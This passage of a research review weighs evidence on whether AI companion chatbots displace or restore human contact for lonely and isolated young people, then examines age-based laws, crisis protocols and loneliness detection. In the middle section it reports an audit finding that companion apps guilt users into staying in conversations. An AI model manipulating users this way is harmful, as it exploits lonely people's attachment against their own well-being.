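| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No, but it grew during the two weeks |
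| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. If 20% of people counted as lonely beforehand, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations would reduce that to about 17%. But loneliness and contact with people both changed in the direction the displacement hypothesis predicts, which no other trial here has shown.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.16 standard deviations). This result is less secure because many participants didn't answer the last survey, more in the one-day group (34%) than in the two-week group (24%). Participants also knew what they had given up, and someone paid to stop using AI may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly. Giving the control group a day without AI should have reduced this problem.

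The trial tested chatbots in general rather than AI companions. About 84% of participants said they used chatbots most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When participants described what had changed, some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Asking a chatbot practical questions can therefore replace human contact even when the user isn't looking for company, as when a student asks ChatGPT instead of her father how to fix her bicycle.

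How much less lonely people became did not depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day. This also suggests that AI can displace more human contact than the hours spent using it would indicate, since a one-minute question to ChatGPT might replace a half-hour phone call. It is unclear whether giving up a companion would have a larger effect. Replika users might have more human contact to regain because they confide in the app, or less because they have fewer people to turn to.

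### Whether chatbots lead back to people

De Freitas describes a six-week trial with university students that provides the most encouraging result for the bridge hypothesis. Students who received a companion designed to support wellbeing became less lonely than those who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. But because the comparison group had no app, the benefit might have come from having any new daily routine, or from the wellbeing content rather than the companionship. Students could also feel more connected to their university without spending more time with people there.

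Guingrich and Graziano found that after one week, people using Replika wanted company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5). The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the third. Chatting with Replika may have reminded people that they like company, which could prompt them to call a friend, but it may equally have left them unsatisfied. Their social health didn't improve, so there is no sign that many of them acted on the feeling.

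Li and Dunn's trial is slight evidence against the idea that relief leads to more human contact. Sam lifted students' moods while they were surrounded by other new students looking for friends. If feeling better made people readier to approach others, these students had a good opportunity to do so, yet after two weeks they were no less lonely than the journal writers. Two weeks may be too short, though, and the university's account gives no figures for how much time students spent with other people.

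The other version of the bridge hypothesis, in which people use a chatbot to practise for real conversations, remains untested because none of these trials asked people to rehearse one. Sam was meant to be supportive, and Replika users could talk about whatever they liked.

Commercial apps may be less effective at leading people back to human contact than the chatbots that researchers build. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional tactics when people tried to leave a conversation, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. In an experiment, these tactics kept people chatting for longer. Someone invited out can still close the app, but may find it harder if the companion seems hurt.

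If Li is right that people need to give care as well as receive it, an app that seems to need its user could feel more satisfying than Sam did. Users could also give it care they would otherwise give a friend. De Freitas proposes this as a separate way AI companions could displace human contact, but nobody has tested it yet.

### What users say about the effects

Before these trials, much of the evidence came from asking users. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed student Replika users, most of whom were lonely, for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, published in January 2024. Many used Replika as a friend, a therapist and an "intellectual mirror" at once. Many also held conflicting beliefs about it, calling it a machine, an intelligence and a human.

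Such a survey can't settle whether the app displaces human contact or leads to more of it, even if researchers ask users directly.

The survey mostly missed students who had found Replika useless, because they had stopped using it, and their absence would make the app look better than it is. It also missed any who had quit after making friends, and their absence would make the app look worse. Users also have to guess how their lives would have gone without the app. A student who tells Replika about an awful day and then calls her sister may believe that the chat gave her the courage to call, but she might have called anyway, and sooner.

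In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more human by day 21 were much more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and relationships (a correlation of 0.71). But their scores on a social health questionnaire were not significantly related to how human they found it. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement or, more likely, people who had grown fond of the chatbot gave it credit for things it hadn't done.

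People can also miss changes in their social lives. In the deactivation trial, 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described little or no change, about as many as described an improvement. Many of them may be right, since the average effect was small. Their answers also fit Kraut's old worry that people find this kind of loss hard to notice.

Public posts avoid some of these problems because people write them without a researcher asking. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of 3,451 active Replika users from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. It matched these users with similar people who used ChatGPT or voice assistants, or who had never posted about AI. After their first forum post, Replika users wrote more about other people, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness,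 depression and suicidal thoughts.

This is hard to interpret because people may download Replika during a crisis, and matching on earlier posts can't fully account for a crisis that has just begun. In interviews with 18 users, Yuan and colleagues heard about both social rehearsal and withdrawal, so each hypothesis probably describes some people.

### Who took part

The table lists the main trials. "Contact" means how much time people spent with others or how often they saw them.

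| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Loneliness | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 adults, average age about 41 | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell as much as with a person | Not measured |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 676 adults, average age about 40 | 7 days | Only reporting loneliness | Fell after each chat, with no build-up | Not measured |
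| UBC Psychology, on Li and Dunn's trial | 296 first-semester students | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Fell only with a fellow student | None reported |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults, average age 34 | 21 days | Word games | No difference | Not measured |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, average age 40 | 28 days | Other versions of ChatGPT | Fell slightly in all groups | Fell slightly in all groups |
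| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | Fell more after two weeks without AI | Rose more during two weeks without AI |

None of these trials studied schoolchildren, and only Li and Dunn's focused on young people. Findings about 40-year-olds may not apply well to 15-year-olds, who are still learning how to make friends and see dozens of potential friends every day. AI companions could do teenagers more harm by displacing human contact, or more good by letting them practice for it.

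None of the trials selected people for being isolated either. Li and Dunn chose first-year students because starting university puts people at risk of loneliness, but Petrova reports that most of them weren't very lonely at the beginning. Dunn cautions that students have many opportunities to meet people, and says AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

The same could be true of a teenager taught at home in a remote village. He may have no fellow student to text, so the finding that a fellow student helps more is of little use to him unless somebody finds him one. His realistic alternatives to a chatbot may be YouTube or doing nothing, and the chatbot looked best against those two after 15 minutes. No trial in the table followed isolated teenagers long enough to show whether it would still look best after a month.

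## Whether isolated users fare worse than other users

Isolated users of AI companions tend to be less happy than other users, but they might be just as unhappy without a chatbot. Safeguards aimed at isolated users make the most sense if companions affect them differently from other users. In the hypothetical town, companions were assumed to harm isolated users at twice the rate of other users. A large survey of Character.AI users found no clear sign of such a difference, although several accounts of the survey say it found one.

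### How many people use Character.AI for company

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang, Robert Kraut and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. They identified companionship use by three methods, and the methods gave very different results.

When people had to choose one main reason for using the chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship over reasons such as entertainment, productivity and curiosity. When they described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, 51.1% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers also used language models to summarise 4,363 chat sessions donated by 244 people and sort them by purpose. More than 80% of the sessions centred on emotional and social support, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for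 Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) concludes that asking users for their reasons could undercount companionship more than sixfold. That probably overstates the problem. A woman who mostly plays fantasy adventures and sometimes talks about her day would correctly name entertainment as her main reason. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), also shows that the keyword question offered "friend" and "partner" as two of its four examples, so some people may have repeated them.

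The software that sorted the conversations may also have mistaken fiction for real distress. In one sample session from the emotional support category, a user wants the strength to carry on a legacy during "an ongoing conflict", which sounds like a scene from a story. People who donated their conversations were more comfortable confiding in chatbots than people who didn't.

### Companionship and well-being

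The survey measured well-being by averaging people's ratings, from 1 to 7, of six statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely" (reverse-scored). Companionship use was linked to lower well-being under all three definitions the researchers used. People who named companionship as their main reason scored 0.47 points lower than otherwise similar people who used the chatbots as intensively. When companionship was defined by the keyword descriptions instead, the gap was 0.32 points. Among people who donated conversations, those with a larger share of companionship sessions also had lower well-being.

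The cause of these users' low well-being is much less clear. In the conversations where people revealed most about themselves, 60.8% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. People with such problems would probably have low well-being whether or not they used Character.AI, and the researchers accept that unhappiness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots. Stanford University (2026) reported that users with few offline contacts "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't compare how people felt before and after.

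The researchers combined time spent, emotional connection and daily habit into a single intensity score. Among people who used the chatbots mainly for company, well-being barely varied with intensity (−0.01 points for each extra point). Among those who used them mainly for other reasons, each extra point of intensity went with 0.29 points more well-being. The gap between the two groups was wider among heavy users because the heavy users with other motives were happier, so SmarterArticles' summary that heavier use "made it worse" is misleading.

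Willingness to confide was associated with lower well-being among people who mainly wanted company (a slope of −0.31), but had no significant relation to it among the rest. Willingness to confide was measured with questions about whether people felt less shy and less embarrassed with a chatbot, so a high score may partly reflect shyness around people.

The results for intensity and confiding both depend on the roughly 133 people who named companionship as their main reason. Neither was significant when the researchers used the keyword descriptions, which put more than 570 people in the companionship group.

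### People with few confidants

The researchers also asked how many relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters, which comes closer to measuring isolation than most surveys in this field do. People with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, although SmarterArticles describes the association as small. Everyone in the survey already used the app, so the finding concerns what isolated users want from it and doesn't show whether isolated people are more likely to download it.

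People with smaller networks had much lower well-being, about half a point lower for each standard deviation decrease in network size. Part of this link comes from how well-being was measured, because three of the six statements are about loneliness, support from other people and belonging.

If companionship use were worse for isolated people, the gap in well-being between companionship users and others should be larger among people with small networks. The table shows that gap for people one standard deviation below and above the average network size. The figures are calculated from the preprint's coefficients, assuming the researchers standardised network size.

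| How the researchers identified companionship | Gap with a small network | Gap with a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | −0.29 | −0.15 |
| Keyword description | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Donated conversations (per unit of the companionship score) | −0.25 | −0.29 |

None of the differences between small and large networks is statistically significant, and the one for donated conversations is in the opposite direction. A real difference in the first row may have gone undetected because so few people named companionship as their main reason. The keyword measure is more informative because it splits the sample almost in half, and the gap on that measure barely varied with network size.

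On the first measure, someone with a small network who mainly wanted company would score about 0.8 points lower than someone with an average network who had other reasons for using a companion. About 0.5 points of that gap is associated with the small network alone. Isolated companionship users can therefore be the unhappiest group in the survey even if companionship use is no worse for them than for anyone else.

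The survey could also have missed a real difference because it covered only users. People with many friends who still use Character.AI mainly for companionship may have another problem, such as depression. Their presence in the sample would make using it for companionship look worse for well-connected users than it is, which could hide a larger effect on isolated users.

### Where the claim of a stronger effect came from

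The 2025 version of the preprint was inconsistent. Its introduction stated that companionship use "predicted lower well-being most strongly for users with limited real-world support", and its abstract made a similar claim. But its results section described the interaction between companionship use and network size as "negligible".

A later revision kept the negligible result but changed the discussion to say that the researchers had found "no evidence" that companionship use offset the lower well-being of people with little support. On these figures, chatbots neither made up for a lack of confidants nor clearly made it worse.

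The stronger claim reappeared in press accounts when the journal published the study in August 2026. SmarterArticles described the effect as "sharpest" among people with the fewest others to talk to. Stanford HAI reported that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks, particularly when they mainly wanted company. It also said that 244 people donated conversations, which is the preprint's figure, while the journal's supplement gives 237. The press accounts seem to have followed the older summary, which the study's regression results didn't support.

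The preprint's figures for heavy use point in the opposite direction from Stanford HAI's description. Heavier users had higher well-being, and the link was stronger among people with small networks (a slope of 0.35) than among people with large ones (0.13). The researchers described the same result as a large network counting for less among heavy users, which is also correct but sounds like a warning.

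This doesn't prove that heavy use helps isolated people. The intensity score is based partly on whether people say they are proud of using chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, and people who are enjoying life may be more likely to agree with such statements. The link between intensity and well-being also disappeared among the people who donated their conversations.

### The argument that companions deepen inequality

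*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a September 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, makes a broader case that isolated users fare worse. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, who work at three universities in Singapore, wrote it. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), it is a framework built on existing evidence rather than a new study. The argument runs roughly as follows:

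1. People with strong relationships use AI companions to supplement them, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation or to cope until a friend is free.
2. Lonely and isolated people use companions as a substitute for human contact.
3. People who do this get less practice with other people, so their social skills gradually decline.
4. Protections that might prevent the harm, above all regulation, are weak.
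5. AI companions therefore widen the gap between well-connected and isolated people.

There is little evidence that the people who practise social skills with chatbots are well connected. In the supplement to the Character.AI study, one user whose comment the researchers filed under social skills described having "trouble making friends, socializing, and maintaining conversations". People with such trouble have the most reason to practise. The best evidence that well-connected people benefit more is Hu's finding that feeling supported by AI was associated with less loneliness mainly among students who already had plenty of support from family and friends. But Hu didn't ask whether those students had used chatbots for practice.

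There is better evidence that isolated people go to chatbots for company than that they replace people with them. The evidence for company-seeking includes the Character.AI finding about small social networks and the British survey in which vulnerable children more often said they had nobody else to talk to. Someone with no friends can seek company from a chatbot without replacing anyone.

Well-connected people can also use chatbots as a substitute for human company. One Character.AI user wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore", and another described being addicted to the characters despite being married with a family. These individual comments can't show how common this is, but they don't fit a neat division between connected users who practise social skills and isolated users who withdraw.

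The decline in social skills is the least tested step. None of the trials or longitudinal studies described so far measured social skills before and after people used a companion. The closest evidence is Folk and Dunn's tentative finding that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated later. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes experiments suggesting that comfort from a chatbot can reduce the need to seek support from people. The participants were students reading imagined scenarios, so the experiments can't show that anyone lost a skill.

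Regulation is indeed weak in many countries, though less so in the US states that now have companion laws.

The argument also has a precedent in Kraut's "rich get richer" finding about the early internet. SmarterArticles reports that extraverts and people with more social support benefited more from using it. But they may not have the same advantage with chatbots, which are friendly to everyone.

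Even if isolated users replace people with chatbots, inequality grows only if they lose more, or gain less, than well-connected users, who have more human contact to lose. In the Character.AI survey, the difference in well-being between people with large and small networks was smaller among heavy users, but the inequality argument implies it should be larger. This result doesn't support the argument, though a single survey can't refute a claim about what happens over years.

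### The case that isolated users gain most

The opposing case is that companions are most useful to people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to, because even a mediocre conversation may be better than none. In *Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas argues that society is doing so badly on loneliness that people should keep an open mind about any tool that helps. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that people use companions partly because they can serve as "training wheels" for human interaction and are accessible to more vulnerable groups.

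Some evidence fits this view. In De Freitas's 15-minute experiment, the companion's advantage was largest when compared with sitting alone, which may be what an isolated person would otherwise be doing. Some Character.AI users also described benefits that would matter most to someone without much company. One found a new friend in a chatbot after losing a close friend in real life. Another formed no "actual connections" with the chatbots but said talking to them eased loneliness and made each day easier to get through.

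The most striking evidence is still the 30 Replika students who volunteered that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. SmarterArticles treats the surveyed students as people who got help from the chatbot that no human in their lives was giving them. But the surveyed students as a group reported high social support as well as loneliness, so it is unclear how many of the 30 were isolated. If most had friends they couldn't bring themselves to tell, the benefit came from having somewhere private to talk, which well-connected people may need too.

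Having few alternatives can also make people easier to exploit. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that some companies design companions to deepen dependence, often at the expense of users' well-being, and that these designs can take advantage of lonely people. If an app makes a boy feel guilty for leaving, he can delete it if he has good friends but may put up with it if he has none. De Freitas himself observes that some apps aim to be exciting and engaging without making users feel heard. Isolated users might therefore gain most from a well-designed companion and lose most from a manipulative one, in which case a study that combined the two kinds would find little difference between isolated users and others.

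A trial could test this by deliberately recruiting isolated people. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Fang, who worked on the ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT, has suggested screening for people with severe loneliness in a follow-up study.

Testing whether companions affect isolated people differently from others would take a very large trial. If half the participants were isolated and a companion's effect on loneliness differed between the two halves by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. None of the trials described so far was that large. A trial with only isolated participants would need about 800 people to detect an effect of the same size. Researchers could use it to test whether isolated people benefit, but not whether they benefit more than others.

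## Safeguards for isolated users and safeguards for everyone

Loneliness was part of the case for California's newest chatbot law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), describes some users as caught in a "societal loneliness epidemic". But the law depends on a user's age, not loneliness.

That makes it a universal safeguard, which applies to all users or to all users below a given age. A targeted safeguard applies only to users identified as being at higher risk, for example because they seem isolated.

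### Whom to protect

Targeting safeguards is most attractive if a small group suffers most of the harm. The argument that companions deepen inequality implies that isolated users are that group, but the survey of Character.AI users found no clear sign that they are.

A better argument for targeting is that blanket bans take the most away from young people with the least support. The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, ran a survey with the research company Surgo Health. Of the respondents who had used generative AI for their mental health (roughly 160 at most), 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. A ban makes little difference to someone who can ring a sister instead, but someone with nobody to ring loses a poor substitute for a friend and gets nothing in return.

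In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who works at a US technology think tank, also opposes blanket bans and recommends "targeted safeguards". Ambrose uses "targeted" to mean aimed at documented harms, so these rules could still cover every child.

One argument for universal safeguards is that most users aren't isolated, so a measure for isolated users would miss most of the people who might come to harm. Companies also can't see who is isolated. Character.AI has only what a teenager types, whereas researchers can ask her in a survey how often she feels left out.

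Labeling users as lonely can also hurt them. A girl who complains to a chatbot about a bad day may feel insulted if it wrongly suggests that she may be lonely. If she is lonely and was hoping nobody had noticed, she may stop confiding in the chatbot or in anyone else. None of the studies described so far tested how teenagers react to such messages, so it is hard to say how often this would happen.

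### A screening example

Suppose a company has 10,000 young users, 10% of whom are isolated, and builds a detector to identify the isolated ones from their chats. It flags 80% of the isolated users and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not isolated | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| All | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Only 800 of the 1,700 flagged users (47%) are isolated. The detector is fairly good, but users who aren't isolated outnumber isolated users nine to one, so even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms.

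The detector also limits how much harm a targeted safeguard could prevent. In the hypothetical town, where companions harm 8% of isolated users and 4% of others, 440 of the 10,000 users would be harmed, but only 100 of those harmed (64 isolated, 36 not) would have been flagged. A universal safeguard could therefore be less than a quarter as effective per person as a targeted one and still prevent as many cases. For flagged users to account for half of all cases, isolated users would have to be 12 times as likely as others to be harmed. Research so far does not suggest a gap that large.

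Targeting works better if the company looks only at people who already use the chatbot for comfort. About 41% of these users might be lonely, according to the earlier estimate based on the Czech survey. A loneliness detector with the same error rates would be right about 85% of the time. But it would probably make more mistakes in this group, because a sociable girl who is upset writes much like a lonely one.

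An existing classifier gives some idea of how accurately software might identify isolated users, though it detects age rather than isolation. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each Reddit post was probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, it identified 74% of those written by teenagers, and 95% of its teenage labels were correct. But the published figures imply that teenagers wrote about 31% of the test posts. If they had written only 10%, about 84% of the teenage labels would have been correct.

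Isolation is probably harder to detect than age. Teenagers reveal their age by mentioning exams and parents, but after one quarrel a popular boy may write that he has no friends, while an isolated boy may ask only about engines and never mention being alone.

### What the rules depend on

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states this year. The table lists some of the main laws, bills and company policies, and what determines whether each applies to a user.

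| Measure | Stage reached | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Behaviour for crisis referrals, age for break reminders |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Takes effect in January 2027, with most duties from July | Age, plus behaviour for crisis responses |
| New York's first companion law | In force | Behaviour for crisis referrals; disclosure covers everyone |
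| New York's ban on "unsafe" features | Takes effect in January 2027 | Age |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Passed committee in April 2026 | Age for the ban on companions; disclosure covers everyone |
| SAFE KIDS Act (US Senate) | Introduced in June 2026 | Age |
| Australia's online safety codes | In force since March 2026 | Age |
| European Union's AI Act | Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in force since February 2025 | Vulnerability |
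| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | In force since November 2025 | Age |
| OpenAI's age prediction | In use since January 2026 | Age, estimated partly from behaviour |

Only the European rule depends on vulnerability. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't list loneliness. Isolation could arguably count as a social situation, but the Act's own examples are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. The rule also doesn't require companies to find out who is vulnerable.

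The strictest proposal in the US Congress is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. The SAFE KIDS Act responds partly to worries about children's emotional dependence on chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

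The two chambers also disagree more broadly on children's online safety. The House passed a package in June, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) noted that a competing Senate measure made its future uncertain. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some of them covering chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

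### Age limits and age checks

Age is much easier to establish than isolation, and being under 18 carries no stigma. Under Adam's Law, companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the phone's operating system will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass on an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over). For chatbots on the web, draft state rules would allow companies to estimate age from a face, check identity documents or use cryptographic proof of age. Asking users their age wouldn't be enough.

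New York's new law also covers people whose age the company hasn't checked. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a company may offer the features prohibited for minors only after an approved check shows that the user isn't a minor. The company must offer at least one method that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the age data immediately after the check. A lonely 25-year-old who refuses every check will therefore get the same restricted version as a minor.

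OpenAI's age prediction software, by contrast, estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and what time of day the person is active. If the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the stricter teenage settings, and adults can restore full access by proving their age with a selfie. The company is thus already inferring a personal characteristic from behaviour, much as a loneliness detector would, but users wrongly flagged as lonely would have no way to prove the mistake.

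Australia's codes require age checks before companion chatbots can provide sexual material and other content unsuitable for children. The codes don't limit how attached children become to a chatbot, so a child could still spend every evening talking to one that provides none of this material.

Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for minors, after about a month's notice during which it limited teenagers to two hours a day. A gradual ending may matter. Namvarpour and colleagues describe recent work that treats notice and support as necessary when a companion relationship ends, and they recommend helping people to leave. None of the studies described so far followed Character.AI's teenagers to see whether they spent more time with friends or just moved to another chatbot.

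Some young people would accept an age limit, though perhaps one lower than 18. Saferinternet.at's *AI chatbots as everyday companions for young people* (2026) surveyed 500 Austrians aged 11 to 17. It found that 53% supported an age limit, and most favoured 14.

None of these age rules cover the older half of the young people in question. A student who moves to a new city at 18 may be lonelier than she was at 16, but most of the protections no longer apply to her.

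### Disclosure and breaks

All 12 state AI companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Washington's law also requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, while several other states require this only when the user is a minor.

Disclosure probably does little for people who are already attached. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, knowing that a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. The experiment with two transcripts is more encouraging, because adolescents felt less close to a chatbot that said it had no feelings. But that chatbot said so during the conversation, and a notice at the top of the screen may not have that effect.

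Break reminders are just as easy to ignore. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires one at least every three hours while a known minor keeps using the chatbot. A boy who talks to Replika for two hours every night could spend 14 hours a week with it without seeing one.

Adam's Law replaces the three-hour reminder with stricter default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, but the boy could still move to another company's. The law also appears to leave a gap, because it deletes the old reminder when it takes effect in January 2027, but the new limits don't start until July.

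Time limits are also an imprecise way to protect lonely users, who may not be the heaviest users. Surgo Health sorted the young people it surveyed into groups by how they used AI, and two of the groups used it more often than the emotionally dependent group. None of the trials described so far tested a reminder or a time limit. The closest evidence is the trial in which adults gave up AI for two weeks and became slightly less lonely, but a complete break is very different from a two-hour limit.

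### Limits on relational language

The new California and New York laws also restrict how chatbots talk to minors. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of Adam's Law, which requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in a child
- claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
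- discouraging breaks, or flattering the child excessively

New York's ban is broader, covering even outputs framed as the chatbot's own opinions. If a girl asks ChatGPT which of two poems it prefers, an honest-sounding answer might break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group, argues that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones.

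These limits apply to all minors, but they probably affect lonely teenagers most, because lonely teenagers are more likely to want comfort from a chatbot. A boy who uses ChatGPT only for chemistry would hardly notice them. The limits therefore have some of the advantages of targeting lonely teenagers without requiring anyone to identify them.

Safeguards that make chatbots colder may deprive lonely teenagers of the short-lived relief that a caring chatbot can give. Reducing dependence may justify that loss, but no trial has tested whether colder chatbots make lonely teenagers less dependent or lead them to turn to other people.

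There is a stronger case for banning the emotional appeals that companion apps use to keep people from leaving. California's ban on discouraging users from taking breaks covers at least some of these appeals, and it takes away little that lonely teenagers would miss.

### Crisis protocols and referral to people

Crisis protocols already target users by behaviour. All 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require software to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response to repeated or severe signs of crisis. New York's first companion law, General Business Law Article 47, includes crisis detection and referral among its main duties, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

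These protocols respond to what a user writes, so they can help a popular teenager in crisis as well as an isolated one. They don't help a teenager who is lonely but not in crisis, because he has no emergency to report and a suicide hotline doesn't provide companionship.

Under Adam's Law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

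Isolated teenagers can't always rely on their parents for protection. In the Jed Foundation's survey, young people whose caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health. Under Adam's Law, a child with no linked parent can't have the default limits relaxed, so the children with the least attentive parents will get the most restricted chatbot. That may protect them or leave them with nobody to talk to.

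Evidence on whether crisis referrals work will come slowly. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many referrals they issued each year, but those figures won't show how many people called the hotline or whether it helped. Adam's Law requires independent audits that describe how companies tested their protections. The first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption could cover many of the small companies that make companion apps.

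### The cost of knowing who is lonely

To infer that someone is lonely, a company has to analyse some of the most private things they write. In the screening example, it would analyse the chats of all 10,000 users and might wrongly record 900 of them as isolated. Even the 800 correct records could attract advertisers, or embarrass people if they leaked.

The new laws partly address this, but only for children under 18. Adam's Law bans companies from selling children's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot and from using it to target advertising in chats.

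New York's law could make a loneliness detector for minors almost impossible. It bars a companion from using information about a user's wellbeing or personal matters that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. A detector that looked for signs of isolation over several weeks would probably need that older information. The law also bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions, so the chatbot couldn't simply ask a teenager whether she feels left out. California's law is less restrictive here, because its default ban on memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

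A company could reduce the privacy risk by responding within a single conversation and storing nothing. If a boy says he has nobody to eat with, the chatbot could suggest a lunchtime club without saving what he said. This approach would miss isolation that shows only over time, but it would avoid creating a list of lonely children.

Companies may profit from the attachment they are supposed to limit. A detector that finds lonely users also finds the people most likely to pay for a companion or spend hours with it. Adam's Law bans one obvious abuse, asking children to spend money to keep the relationship going.

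Companies would also choose how sensitive the detector is. Suppose the company in the example raises its threshold, so that the detector flags only 40% of isolated users and 2% of the others. It would then make 400 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, so 69% of its flags would be correct instead of 47%. The company could advertise this as an improvement in accuracy even though the detector would miss 600 isolated users instead of 200.

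Outsiders can check universal design rules more easily than safeguards meant only for isolated users. A regulator can open an account as a fifteen-year-old and see whether the chatbot professes love, but can't easily tell whether it has failed to identify a lonely user. However, companies can weaken universal rules before they pass. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write state rules so that they exempt some of the companies' key products. These exemptions could matter a great deal if they cover general assistants, since many young people confide in those rather than in dedicated companion apps.

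In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. Replika's maker wasn't on the list. The inquiry is a study without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it doesn't require any company to change its product. The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), are a separate matter.

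### Measures fitted to groups of young people

Surgo Health (2026), working with the non-profit Young Futures and the Jed Foundation, proposes an approach between a rule for everyone and a detector for individuals. It surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 and divided those who used AI into six groups, which the table lists from least to most frequent users.

| Group | Share of all respondents | Description |
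|---|---|---|
| Low-Use Anxious Skeptics | 10% | Distressed, and distrustful of AI |
| Thriving Light-Touch Pragmatists | 32% | Well supported, and keep AI at a distance |
| Worried Strivers | 7% | Under pressure, and anxious about the future |
| Emotionally Entangled Superusers | 9% | Vulnerable, and turn to AI for connection and coping |
| High-Hope, High-Use Skill-Builders | 10% | Optimistic, and use AI to learn and create |
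| Curious Low-Concern Learners | 10% | Confident and socially grounded |

Another 21% had never used AI, and 1% didn't know what AI tools were. The "emotionally entangled" are therefore about 12% of the young people who use AI. The distressed young people in the first group mostly avoid it, so unhappiness doesn't always lead people to chatbots.

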